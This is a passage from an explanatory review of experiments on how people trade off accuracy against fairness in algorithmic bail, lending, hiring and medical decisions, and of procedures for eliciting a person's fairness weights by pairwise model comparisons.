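| False positive rate for white people | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.2 | −0.8 |

In the bail scenario, removing a 20-point gap raises the chance of being chosen by about 4 percentage points. Cutting both false positive rates by only 3 points does the same.

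Each percentage point counts about four times as much in the loan scenario as in the bail scenario. The rates ran from 0 to 10% for loans and from 10% to 50% for bail, a range four times as wide, and people apparently judged each figure relative to the others they had seen. The order of priorities still holds, because all three displayed rates had the same range within a scenario, but this is a reason not to treat the coefficients as fixed values that people place on a percentage point.

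Participants' stated priorities differed from their choices. When asked directly for the most important goal, 26% in the bail scenario and 24% in the loan scenario named equal false positive rates, while 20% and 18% named low false positive rates. Yet in their choices, the people who named fairness gave the four measures much the same order of importance as everyone else did. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have given the answer they thought was expected of them.

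A third possibility is that many participants never did the subtraction. Bansak and Paulson checked for this by comparing people who spent more and less time on the survey, and people with and without a degree. The gap had virtually the same effect in all of these groups. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because even careful participants with degrees may have read the three figures on the screen without subtracting.

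People gave the gap about the same weight for algorithms as for human judges, although public controversy about biased algorithms might suggest that they hold algorithms to a stricter standard of fairness. On average they preferred human judges to algorithms with equally good figures. An algorithm needed a crime rate 8 points lower to be liked as much as a human judge, and no reduction in the gap alone would have made up the difference.

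### A bias towards brunettes

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, recruited 777 US adults in 2025 and assigned each to one scenario: prison sentencing, health insurance, mortgages or hiring. About half of them, between 97 and 99 per scenario, answered a question about fairness and accuracy. It described an AI system that favours brunettes, and explained that correcting the bias would make the system treat some people too harshly, for example by giving long sentences to low-risk prisoners. Participants had to imagine that they were the prisoner or applicant and recommend one of four versions of the system:

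| Version of the system | Prison | Insurance | Mortgage | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours brunettes, otherwise correct | 45 | 44 | 42 | 37 |
| Moderately favours brunettes, slightly incorrect | 35 | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| Slightly favours brunettes, moderately incorrect | 9 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Does not favour brunettes, highly incorrect | 10 | 10 | 16 | 18 |

Bosri and colleagues count the first two versions as favouring accuracy. By that measure, 80% of participants favoured accuracy for prison sentences, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for jobs.

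The same answers can support a milder conclusion, that many people would give up a little accuracy for fairness but few would give up a lot. Across the four scenarios, 392 people answered, and 168 of them (43%) chose the version with no loss of accuracy. The other 57% accepted at least slightly incorrect results in return for less bias. Only 14% wanted to remove the bias completely if that meant highly incorrect results. Mourali and colleagues found a similar pattern, but the comparison can't go further because nobody knows what percentage participants had in mind for "slightly" or "highly" incorrect.

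Participants' written explanations help show why accuracy was so popular. Some thought that favouring one group was more acceptable than marginalising one. Others reasoned that brunettes were a small part of the population and that everyone else would at least get a correct result. Many thought a wrong decision was unfair no matter who received it, so they also considered the inaccurate system less fair.

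### Why the results differ

Bansak and Paulson's finding that the gap between the groups' error rates matters least doesn't necessarily mean that people care little about fairness, though it is the finding that seems to contradict Mourali and colleagues most directly. The analysis also counts each group's error rate separately, and the gap can't change unless one of those rates does. The gap's coefficient therefore captures only the concern that remains after both rates are counted. Much of what people would ordinarily call concern for fairness is in the coefficient for the minority error rate.

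Take a judge who wrongly jails 10% of low-risk white defendants and 30% of low-risk minority defendants. There are several ways to close this gap, and the coefficients imply very different reactions to them:

| Change | New rates (white / minority) | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce errors against minorities | 10% / 10% | +20 points |
| Meet in the middle | 20% / 20% | +6 points |
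| Increase errors against white people | 30% / 30% | −8 points |

All three changes remove the same 20-point gap. People strongly favour the one that helps minorities at nobody's expense, and reject levelling down. The equal-impact algorithm in Mourali and colleagues' follow-up meets in the middle, replacing refusal rates of 5% and 25% with 15% for everyone. Bansak and Paulson's participants would also have preferred that change, unless the crime rate rose by more than about 5 or 6 points. That figure is not directly comparable with the 12 points in the follow-up, which measure accuracy rather than crime. In both experiments, though, people would accept some loss of accuracy or rise in crime to equalise errors between groups.

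The studies also presented fairness in different ways. Mourali and colleagues put it in the name of one of the two options, and in the follow-up they stated both groups' refusal rates side by side, with little else to consider. Bansak and Paulson left participants to work out the gap from a table. A survey about medical AI suggests that an indirect sign of unfairness may have little effect. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to choose between visits to a clinic for a rash. People were 32.5 points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed specialists than if it did worse than a general practitioner. Training on representative data added 11.9 points compared with no information about the data. People were no less likely to choose a visit when told that the data were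 disproportionately white, male and wealthy than when told nothing about the data. They may have assumed the worst when they had no information, or may not have connected skewed data with worse diagnoses.

Bosri and colleagues tested a different kind of bias. They chose hair colour to keep participants' views about real social groups out of the answers, and wrote "favours" because a harsher word might have pushed people towards the socially acceptable answer. Both decisions are defensible, but they remove much of what makes unequal treatment objectionable to many people, since there is no history of excluding people from mortgages because they are blonde or brunette. The 75% who put accuracy first for mortgages therefore doesn't show how many people would accept a bias against women or Black applicants.

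The studies also differed in who would bear the loss of accuracy. In the loan follow-up it was mainly a bank, and in Bansak and Paulson's bail scenario it was the public, through crime. Bosri and colleagues' participants had to imagine themselves as the applicant or prisoner, knowing that the unbiased system would treat people more harshly than they deserved. An earlier experiment, *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), suggests that who bears the loss affects people's choices. Its participants chose between models for making investments. Many reached a point at which they put fairness ahead of performance when the returns went to other people, but not when they were investing for themselves.

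### Differences between people

In Mourali and colleagues' main experiment, the probability of choosing the equal-impact algorithm was .66 for Democrats, .54 for independents and .33 for Republicans. It was higher for women than for men (.62 versus .49), and higher for Black participants than for white participants (.66 versus .54). Age made no significant difference. People who believed that a just society meets needs and shares things equally were more likely to choose the algorithm, while those who believed in rewarding contribution or status were less likely to.

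Republicans and Democrats started from different positions, but a larger loss of accuracy reduced support for the equal-impact algorithm by about as much in both parties. Mourali and colleagues see possible common ground because conservatives preferred that algorithm when inequality was large enough. Their subgroup results give less support to this view, since Republicans leaned towards the more accurate algorithm even at the largest disparity and were at best indifferent, when the loss of accuracy was only 5 points.

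Bansak and Paulson, by contrast, found similar priorities across parties and races, probably because their question did not name a principle. Americans already argue about discrimination in terms close to "equal treatment" and "equal impact", whereas almost everyone wants less crime and fewer wrongful detentions. Bansak and Paulson did find a smaller version of the same division. Democrats and non-white participants gave noticeably more weight to errors against minorities than to errors against white people, while Republicans weighed the two equally.

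Party and gender account for only part of the variation. In the follow-up, Mourali and colleagues estimated how far individuals differ in their general inclination towards the equal-impact algorithm, and found a variance of 5.97 on the log-odds scale, or a standard deviation of about 2.4. The difference between Democrats and Republicans on that scale is about 1.4. Here is what the estimate implies for three people, one of average inclination and the others one standard deviation to either side:

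| Accuracy loss (points) | Leans towards equal impact | Average | Leans towards accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .98 | .83 | .30 |
| 5 | .96 | .68 | .16 |
| 10 | .88 | .38 | .05 |
| 15 | .67 | .15 | .02 |

The first person would probably accept a loss of 15 points, and the last would probably refuse a loss of 2. If inclinations follow a bell curve, which is an assumption of the model, about a third of people are more extreme than either of them, so the indifference point of 8 points is a poor guess about any particular person. An older study, *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019), found similar diversity when people could pick from a range of models. Their choices were spread widely between reducing errors and reducing disparity.

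Professionals also disagree, though perhaps less. In *From Awareness to Action* (2026), a survey of public health researchers, 84% would accept some loss of accuracy for fairness, 6% would accept a significant loss, and 10% would accept none. Only about 70 people answered, and the answer options did not specify how much accuracy would be lost.

### Differences between contexts

The type of decision mattered much less than the person making the choice. Mourali and colleagues' participants chose the equal-impact algorithm in 54.8% of lending cases, 53.9% of insurance cases and 51.9% of healthcare cases. Bansak and Paulson found the same order of priorities for bail and loans. In Bosri and colleagues' data, the differences among the four scenarios, including the one between prisons and jobs, could easily be due to chance (p = .70). However, each scenario had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment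 could have missed a moderate difference.

Bosri and colleagues asked whether people would accept a less biased system if it might reveal something sensitive about an applicant. In the hiring scenario 76% put fairness first, but in the mortgage scenario 60% put privacy first. The sensitive information was a criminal record in the hiring scenario and membership of a minority group in the mortgage scenario, and some participants thought an employer ought to know about a criminal record. So the answers may depend more on the information at risk than on the type of decision.

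The evidence is mixed on whether people favor accuracy over fairness more when the stakes are high. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked people to choose among three algorithms that balanced accuracy and equality differently. Participants gave accuracy more weight when predictions could affect patients' life expectancy. In Mourali and colleagues' experiment, severe consequences slightly increased support for the fairer algorithm. The two results may be compatible, because Mourali and colleagues described the harm of being refused, which makes an unequal refusal rate look worse, whereas an inaccurate medical prediction can endanger any patient.

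All of these choices were hypothetical, and none of the three main experiments compared people who had recently faced such a decision with people who had not. Some evidence suggests that people choose differently when they have something at stake. Women were 13 points more likely than men to choose the equal-impact algorithm in Mourali and colleagues' main experiment, where the disadvantaged group varied, and 24 points more likely in the follow-up, where the disadvantaged group was always women. Participants in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* chose the fair model less often when their own gender had the advantage. Mourali and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with recent loan applicants and small business owners, whose views may differ from those of the general public.

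## Which meaning of fairness people choose

Researchers who ask how much accuracy people would give up must first pick a fairness criterion. Mourali and colleagues, in their follow-up, used refusal rates among qualified applicants, and Bansak and Paulson used false positive rates. Other researchers have studied which criterion people prefer. People disagree about that too, and many want something other than the usual criteria.

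### Equal outcomes or equal errors

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause looked for the fairness criterion that best matches ordinary people's judgements. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 100 for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed the race, gender and true outcome of ten imaginary people, along with two equally accurate algorithms' predictions about them. Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory.

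The researchers then used each participant's answers to infer which of four fairness criteria the participant favored. Each criterion started with a probability of 25%. Suppose that on some question a believer in demographic parity would pick Algorithm 1 with a probability of 70%, and believers in the other three criteria would pick it with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 30%. If the participant picks Algorithm 1, the probabilities of the four criteria become 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. A program then chose the next question to distinguish between the criteria as quickly as possible. About 20 questions were enough, whereas at least 600 would have been needed if they were chosen at random.

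These are the numbers of participants whose answers matched each criterion with a probability above 80%:

| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80 | 73 |
| Equal accuracy | 0 | 3 |
| Equal false negative rates | 4 | 0 |
| Predictive parity | 2 | 0 |
| No clear match | 14 | 24 |

This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to want equal error rates in criminal justice and equal accuracy in medicine. But demographic parity is the easiest criterion to judge from a picture of ten people, because you can count the positive predictions in each group and ignore the true outcomes. To check whether this had affected the result, they gave a few participants a menu that showed the gap under every criterion. Demographic parity matched 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20, fewer than half, in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues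 still regard this as confirmation of their original finding.

A year later, a more direct test gave a different answer. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model for bail decisions. The researchers used four properties, each with an equal and an unequal version:

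| Property | Unequal version (one race / the other) | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% / 53% | 61% for both |
| Wrongly refused bail (false positive rate) | 45% / 24% | 35% for both |
| Granted bail | 65% / 41% | 53% for both |
| Race as an input | Used | Not used |

Each participant compared two models with opposite flaws. In one pair, for example, one model had equal false positive rates for white and Black defendants but unequal accuracy, and the other had the reverse. There were six such pairs, each in two versions, one disadvantaging white defendants and the other Black defendants.

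Participants preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy by 54% to 15% when white defendants were worse off, and by 57% to 18% when Black defendants were. The rest were unsure. Some participants may have just picked the more accurate model. If the two groups are the same size, the model with equal false positive rates is right 66% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the model with equal accuracy.

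Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to equal bail rates, by 47% to 16%, but only when white defendants were worse off. In the other nine versions, participants showed no statistically significant preference, and at least 24% favoured each side. Harrison and colleagues concluded that a developer who puts such a choice to the public is unlikely to get a consensus.

Equal bail rates are a form of demographic parity, so this result conflicts with the earlier one. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the displays may explain the difference, since their study showed bar charts of rates instead of pictures of individuals. The set of criteria tested probably matters too. The table from the 2019 experiment did not include equal false positive rates among its four criteria, so no participant's choices could be matched to them. Srivastava and colleagues included them only after removing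 demographic parity, so they never compared the two directly. In that version, most participants' choices could not be confidently matched to any criterion.

Some participants in the bail experiment also distinguished between "unbiased" and "fair". About 39% rated at least one model as not biased or only somewhat biased, yet also as not fair or only somewhat fair. One of them accepted that a model that wrongly refused bail to 35% of each race was unbiased, but thought the error rate was too high, so a fairness gap of zero would not satisfy this person.

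### Beliefs about where the gap comes from

Some people don't want to close a gap if they think it has a legitimate cause. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, to rate systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three combined systems:

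- 88% accurate for both races
- 83% accurate for both races
- 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models performed equally well, or when participants had no information about them, participants rated systems higher if they were equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed by 10 points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. This is odd, because the system with 88% for both is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues think participants judged each system against the original figures. Participants may also have doubted that a system could really reach 88% for Race B.

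Participants' ratings depended on the apparent cause of the difference in accuracy. When the race with the more accurate model also had 3 or 20 times as much training data, the ratings of the three systems no longer differed significantly. When it had less data, a shortage of data could not explain the other race's lower accuracy, and participants more clearly favoured keeping the difference. The small sample limits these conclusions, because of the 380 people who started the survey, the researchers kept only the 85 who finished it and passed checks for attention and consistency.

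### Equal treatment and favouring the marginalised

The broadest agreement is about a principle and not a metric. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with US residents, 598 of whom read about hiring and 595 about bail. Participants read one of four descriptions of an algorithm that recommends whom to interview or release:

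- It favours members of historically marginalised groups over similar people from other groups (the researchers call this "affirmative").
- It favours members of historically privileged groups in the same way ("discriminatory").
- It is equally likely to recommend people from any group ("fair").
- No information about groups.

The descriptions did not name any particular group and avoided the words "affirmative" and "discriminatory". Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

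The algorithm that treated everyone equally got the highest ratings in both experiments, and liberals and conservatives rated it alike. Participants generally disliked the one that favoured the privileged, and liberals disliked it most. In hiring, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm about as highly as the equal-treatment one, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In bail, white participants rated the affirmative algorithm lower than other participants did on all four measures. Liberals there rated it higher than conservatives did, but not by a statistically significant amount. Race made no significant difference in hiring, and neither did gender in either experiment.

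Lima and colleagues trace these divisions to disagreement about who is marginalised. People who don't think a group has been wronged see an algorithm that favours it as ordinary discrimination. The researchers asked participants which groups in their country came to mind as historically marginalised. About 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were more likely to name each of these groups in the hiring experiment, and white participants were less likely to name racial minorities in the bail experiment.

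The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers showed that groups of people who differ in one answer also differ in the other. They did not show that one answer leads to the other. The bail results also fit imperfectly, because liberals named more groups there too but did not rate the affirmative algorithm significantly higher. The disagreement is hard to shift with information. Some participants first read two paragraphs about historical injustice in hiring or bail, which had no significant effect on their ratings of any algorithm.

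The bank with twenty applicants can approach equal opportunity with the least loss of accuracy by using separate thresholds. But this is also an affirmative algorithm in this sense, because the protected group has the lower threshold. Many conservatives would presumably see it as discrimination, however small the fairness gap became.

The agreement on equal treatment also leaves open what equal treatment means. An algorithm that is equally likely to recommend people from any group might approve the same share of each group or give the same answer to people with the same qualifications, but it can't do both when qualifications differ between groups.

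### Support for criteria that conflict

Burda and van Otterloo (2026), in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, tried to translate principles into metrics by writing 12 plain statements about hiring that people could agree or disagree with, and linking each to one of six definitions of fairness. The 51 respondents broadly supported leaving sensitive attributes such as gender out of the decision, and also supported equal error rates. They disagreed about demographic parity when base rates differ.

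Burda and van Otterloo use an example dataset to show that popular metrics can conflict in practice. For example, only one of the bank's three options, a threshold of .30 for everyone, ignores groups and comes close to equalising both error rates. It narrows the gap among good payers and approves 75% of defaulters in one group and 80% in the other. It is also the least accurate option, and someone who agrees with both popular statements may not realise that they have accepted a loss of 15 points of accuracy.

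Support for leaving out sensitive attributes may also rest on a misunderstanding. An applicant's race can still influence a model that never receives it, through related information such as a postcode. In the bail experiment, Harrison and colleagues found that participants mostly took "not using race" to mean that race played no part. When a model that did not use race still treated the races unequally, only about 6% of written answers cited the inequality as a sign that race, or something related to it, was involved.

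### When people write their own criteria

Two small studies in Glasgow gave people without AI expertise the job developers normally do. Both used a credit-rating model trained on the German Credit data, which describes each applicant with 20 features. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues asked participants to choose which features the model should not discriminate on, pick a metric for each, and set a fairness tolerance. Each session took nearly two hours.

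The 26 people in the main analysis chose about six features each to check for discrimination. Gender and being a foreign worker were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, and 12 chose the number of dependents. Credit amount was the only one of the 20 features that nobody chose.

Participants paired a feature with a metric 128 times. They chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), which requires that a person's prediction stay the same if only that feature changes. They defined their own metric 28 times, usually by combining existing ones, and chose equal opportunity 20 times. Nobody chose demographic parity. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, so it makes little sense to ask which metric those 20 prefer overall.

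This result differs sharply from the 2019 experiment, where demographic parity matched 80 people out of 100. The Glasgow participants read explanations of each metric's strengths and weaknesses and could choose metrics that protect individuals, which the earlier experiment did not include. The Glasgow study also used a different kind of sample, in another country, and asked about loans. Any of these differences could explain the result.

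Participants set strict tolerances, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness on age, which means that changing an applicant's age group should alter the prediction for no more than about 6 people in 100. The average for equalised odds on foreign workers was about 3%, while developers often allow a difference of 10 percentage points between groups. However, participants did not have to give up any accuracy, so these figures are closer to what they would ideally want than to what they would choose if fairness reduced accuracy.

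The researchers left four other participants out of the main analysis because those participants had a different idea of fairness. They thought a fair model judges everyone by the same relevant facts about their ability to repay, whatever the results for each group.

Luo and colleagues made room for that view in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. They asked 18 people to explain in their own words what fairness meant, and then helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. The participants produced 47:

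| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Existing metrics combined | 8 | Changing an applicant's gender never changes the prediction, and men and women get good ratings at the same rate |
| A new metric for outcomes | 6 | A limit on the share of all good payers whom the model rejects |
| A rule about how the model works | 18 | Gender and age carry no weight, and credit history carries the most |

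Rules about the model's workings became the most common kind once the tool allowed them. Participants also drew their own group boundaries. One wanted to protect applicants under 25 or over 65, whereas researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the young. Three people proposed a limit on how often good payers are rejected, without comparing groups, which guards against levelling down.

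The two studies had 26 and 18 participants, mostly young and well educated, so neither can show how common these views are. The method may also have shaped the answers, because both tools presented fairness as choosing features from a list, and participants in both studies saw the same eight standard metrics before they made up their own.

### What a slider has already decided

Suppose the bank gives its users a slider that runs from "more accurate" to "fairer". Before anyone touches it, the developer must decide which gap it will narrow. Here are the bank's three options again:

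| | .55 for everyone | .30 for everyone | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 55% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity gap (points) | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| Demographic parity gap (points) | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Same rule for both groups | Yes | Yes | No |

If the slider measures fairness by equal opportunity, it runs from a threshold of .55 for everyone to separate thresholds. It leaves out .30 for everyone, which has the same gap as separate thresholds but makes more mistakes. If the slider measures fairness by demographic parity, it runs from .55 for everyone to .30 for everyone. It leaves out separate thresholds, which make more mistakes than .55 for everyone and have a larger gap in approval rates. The two sliders could look identical on the screen. A user who wants equal approval rates but has the equal opportunity slider would double the gap in approval rates, from 10 points to 20,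 by moving the slider towards "fairer".

The developer also chooses which groups the slider compares. If it narrows the gap between men and women, users cannot use it to express a wish to protect unskilled workers or people over 65. They also cannot say that the model should ignore age, or that they would rather not have a model. That last view was common in the bail experiment, where most participants (58% to 81%) preferred a human judge to either model in 8 of the 12 versions.

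The bank could ask people about the criterion and the groups before it shows them a slider, but a thorough answer takes time. The Glasgow sessions lasted about an hour and a half to two hours with a researcher present, and 9 of the 26 participants in the first study said that understanding the metrics took considerable effort. The 12 statements from Burda and van Otterloo are much quicker to answer, but a person who agrees with two conflicting statements hasn't said which one they would give up. Forced choices like those in the bail experiment show which one a person would give up, but they compare only one pair at a time. Four properties make six pairs, and the eight metrics in the Glasgow studies would make 28.

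## Learning a person's trade-off by comparing whole models

A bank that has chosen a fairness criterion must still decide how much profit or accuracy to give up for it. Most people would struggle to express that trade-off as a numerical weight, so researchers have developed elicitation procedures, which infer a person's preference from their answers or choices. In some procedures, people rate how important each goal is, and in others they choose between two finished models.

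### Rating the importance of each goal

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated importance ratings with a hypothetical policy maker who has three goals for a model trained on the German Credit data:

- a high average profit per applicant
- a small demographic parity gap between applicants under 26 and older ones
- a small gap between the two age groups' error rates.

The policy maker compares the goals two at a time, rating how much more one matters than the other on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. An established technique, the Analytic Hierarchy Process, turns these ratings into weights that add up to 1. If profit and parity are equally important, and each matters twice as much as error rates, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

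Ratings can contradict each other. Rating profit nine times as important as parity and twice as important as error rates implies that error rates matter 4.5 times as much as parity. If the person then rates parity above error rates, the system asks them to try again. It reconciles smaller conflicts by using the main eigenvector of the ratings table as the weights.

A program then looks for the pair of thresholds, one for each age group, that minimises

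$$-w_1\,\frac{\text{profit in dollars}}{100} + w_2\,\frac{|\text{parity gap}|}{0.1} + w_3\,\frac{|\text{error-rate gap}|}{0.1}.$$

These are the results for four sets of ratings:

| Priority | Weights (profit / parity / error rates) | Thresholds (under 26 / older) | Profit per applicant | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | .82 / .09 / .09 | 95.0% / 92.7% | $130 | −0.06 | 0.11 |
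| Parity | .09 / .82 / .09 | 84.4% / 85.9% | $40 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Error rates | .09 / .09 / .82 | 50.9% / 47.4% | −$250 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Balanced | .4 / .4 / .2 | 95.1% / 94.6% | $110 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

A parity gap of −0.06 means the approval rate for people under 26 is 6 points lower. Shifting most of the weight from profit to parity closes that gap, but it lowers profit from $130 to $40 and widens the error-rate gap from 0.11 to 0.14. Shifting the weight to error rates instead lowers both thresholds to about 50%, and the bank loses $250 per applicant.

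The balanced ratings nearly close the parity gap for only $20 per applicant, but the 1-point difference between the balanced model and the parity model means little because the test set is small. It contains 200 people, of whom about 38 would be under 26 if the split matched the full data. In that case, changing one decision about a young applicant would move the parity gap by more than 2 points.

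The error-rate figure can also mislead because it combines two differences that can cancel out. It is five times the difference in false positive rates minus the difference in true positive rates. If the bank approves older defaulters 2 percentage points more often than young ones, and older good payers 10 percentage points more often, the figure is zero even though the bank favours older people in both cases.

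Each rating implies how much profit the policy maker would give up to narrow the parity gap. The policy maker compares $100 of profit per applicant with 0.1 of parity gap, or 10 points, so "equally important" means giving up $10 per applicant for each point. The highest rating for parity means giving up $90 a point, and the highest rating for profit means giving up about $1.10. These amounts depend on the units the developer picked. If the question had compared 10 points with $50, "equally important" would have meant $5 a point, and a policy maker who answered without thinking about the units would have got a different model.

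Zhang and colleagues expected people to find the ratings difficult. As an alternative for future work, they suggested showing someone two options, each with its profit and gaps, and asking which is better.

### Choosing between two models

Other researchers were already developing that idea under the name metric elicitation. The "metric" is the formula by which someone implicitly scores models, and the aim is to recover it from their choices. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced the approach for yes-or-no predictions, without considering groups. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended it to fairness. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, their formula for the cost of a model is

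$$(1-\lambda)\,(a_1\,\text{FNR} + a_2\,\text{FPR}) + \lambda\,(b_1\,|\Delta\text{FNR}| + b_2\,|\Delta\text{FPR}|).$$

The first bracket contains the model's overall false negative and false positive rates, and the second contains the gaps between the groups in those rates. The person prefers whichever model has the lower cost. Their preference has three parts:

- The error weights, a₁ and a₂, say how bad each kind of mistake is.
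- The fairness weights, b₁ and b₂, say how bad a gap in each rate is.
- λ, between 0 and 1, says how much the gaps count against the mistakes.

Only the ratio between a₁ and a₂ matters, so the researchers scale them to make their squares add up to 1, and do the same for b₁ and b₂.

In the example of the bank with twenty applicants, suppose someone thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad and cares only about the gap among good payers. Then a₁ and a₂ are both about .71, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.

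| | .55 for everyone | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, all applicants | 27% | 18% |
| False positive rate, all applicants | 33% | 56% |
| Weighted errors | 43 | 52 |
| Gap in false negative rates (points) | 23 | 3 |

Separate thresholds add about 9.3 to the weighted errors and reduce the gap by 20. The two models are equally good when 9.3(1 − λ) = 20λ, which gives a λ of about .32. Someone who prefers separate thresholds must have a λ above .32, and someone who prefers .55 for everyone must have one below it. So a single choice narrows down λ without the person having to state it. Hiranandani and colleagues ask people to choose between models because people are often inaccurate when they put an absolute number on quality.

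A simplified search shows how quickly this works. Suppose a person's λ is .30, the developer already knows their other weights, and the developer can always find two models whose break-even λ is in the middle of the remaining range.

| Question | Break-even λ | Model chosen | λ must be between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .5 | More accurate | 0 and .5 |
| 2 | .25 | Fairer | .25 and .5 |
| 3 | .375 | More accurate | .25 and .375 |
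| 4 | .3125 | More accurate | .25 and .3125 |
| 5 | .2813 | Fairer | .2813 and .3125 |
| 6 | .2969 | Fairer | .2969 and .3125 |
| 7 | .3047 | More accurate | .2969 and .3047 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven answers reduce it to 1/128 of its original width.

### What the full procedure asks

In reality, the developer doesn't know the other weights either. A choice between two models depends on all the weights at once, so the procedure uses artificial models to isolate each part.

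The procedure first finds the error weights by having the person compare models that have the same error rates in both groups. There are no gaps between the groups, so the person's choice depends only on mistakes. To find the fairness weights, the procedure then uses models that approve everyone in one group, and later models that refuse everyone in it, while varying the other group's error rates. These choices depend on both mistakes and gaps, but the error weights are already known, so their effect can be subtracted.

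The last stage finds λ. It uses models that decide by coin toss for every group but one, and that make each kind of error in the remaining group at least as often as a coin toss would. For any candidate λ, the procedure can calculate which of these models should best suit a person with that λ. The closer the candidate is to the person's real λ, the more they should like its model. The procedure takes five evenly spaced candidates, asks the person to compare each one's model with the next, and keeps the half of the range that must contain the favourite. Each halving takes four comparisons, so reducing the range to 1/128 takes 28 answers, instead of the seven needed if one comparison were enough to halve it.

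These artificial models keep the mathematics simple, but no bank would use them. Someone asked about a model that refuses every applicant from one group might object on principle, and their answer would then be weak evidence of how they weigh ordinary gaps.

### How many questions it takes

The paper's formula gives about 550 comparisons for a yes-or-no decision about two groups, at the precision used in its simulations (roughly one part in a thousand). Only 40 of these are needed to find λ. The formula repeats each search for weights four times, which is useful when there are several weights to adjust in turn. With only two kinds of error, each search has to find just one ratio, so one pass would be enough and the total would be about 170.

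Greater precision requires few extra comparisons, because doubling it adds only one halving to each search. Adding groups requires many more if the person might care about some pairs of groups more than others. Five groups make ten pairs, which brings the formula's total to about 3,600 comparisons. If the person cares equally about every pair, the total stays at about 550.

The procedure can also tolerate some wrong answers. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that a person answers correctly when the costs of two models differ by more than a certain amount, and may answer either way when they are closer. They prove that the error in the estimated error weights and fairness weights then grows at most with the square root of that amount. The guarantee for λ is weaker because the search for it uses the weights already estimated. One part of the possible error in λ grows with the fourth root of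 the same amount, so halving that part would require a person who can detect differences one-sixteenth the size.

The guarantee does not cover a careless answer to an easy question. If the person in the example had clicked the wrong model in question 1, the search would have continued between .5 and 1. Even with six correct answers after that, it would have put λ at just over .5 instead of .30. The developer might notice that all six answers pointed the same way, but the basic procedure has no step for going back to an earlier question.

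Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated people with randomly generated preferences, and recovered those preferences closely. When they used the results to rank 100 models on each of four real datasets, the rankings almost perfectly matched those of the simulated people. Learning only λ and using standard accuracy for the other weights gave worse rankings, which suggests that a developer shouldn't just assume the error and fairness weights. But the simulated people chose according to the same formula that the procedure was designed to recover, so these tests can't show whether the formula describes real people.

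### What the formula assumes

The procedure assumes that the person has a preference of this form and keeps it through hundreds of questions. They also have to read the error rates for each group, which means eight rates per question with two groups (four for each model) and 20 with five.

The formula also treats every point of a gap as equally bad, so a 20-point gap counts twice as much as a 10-point gap. To allow for people who mind large gaps disproportionately, Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, use squared differences, so the 20-point gap counts four times as much. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance, so they run the earlier kind of search in several small regions, estimate the slope in each, and reconstruct the curve from the slopes.

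This version needs at most three comparisons per halving. The total number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and the researchers prove that no method based on such comparisons could do much better. They again tested the method on simulated people. They acknowledge that a formula with a fixed form may not suit everyone, that they have not settled who should answer the questions, and that mistakes in learning a fairness preference could harm the groups it is supposed to protect.

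Squaring the differences assumes that people mind each extra point more as the gap grows, but the opposite may be true. In the follow-up survey by Mourali and colleagues, the average participant would give up only about 2.7 times as much accuracy to remove a 20-point gap as to remove a 4-point one. The original formula would make the larger gap worth 5 times as much, and squared differences would make it worth 25 times as much. The survey's design may have produced part of this pattern, but the result doesn't support squaring. It is also unclear whether any weighted sum is the right form.

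### Tests with people

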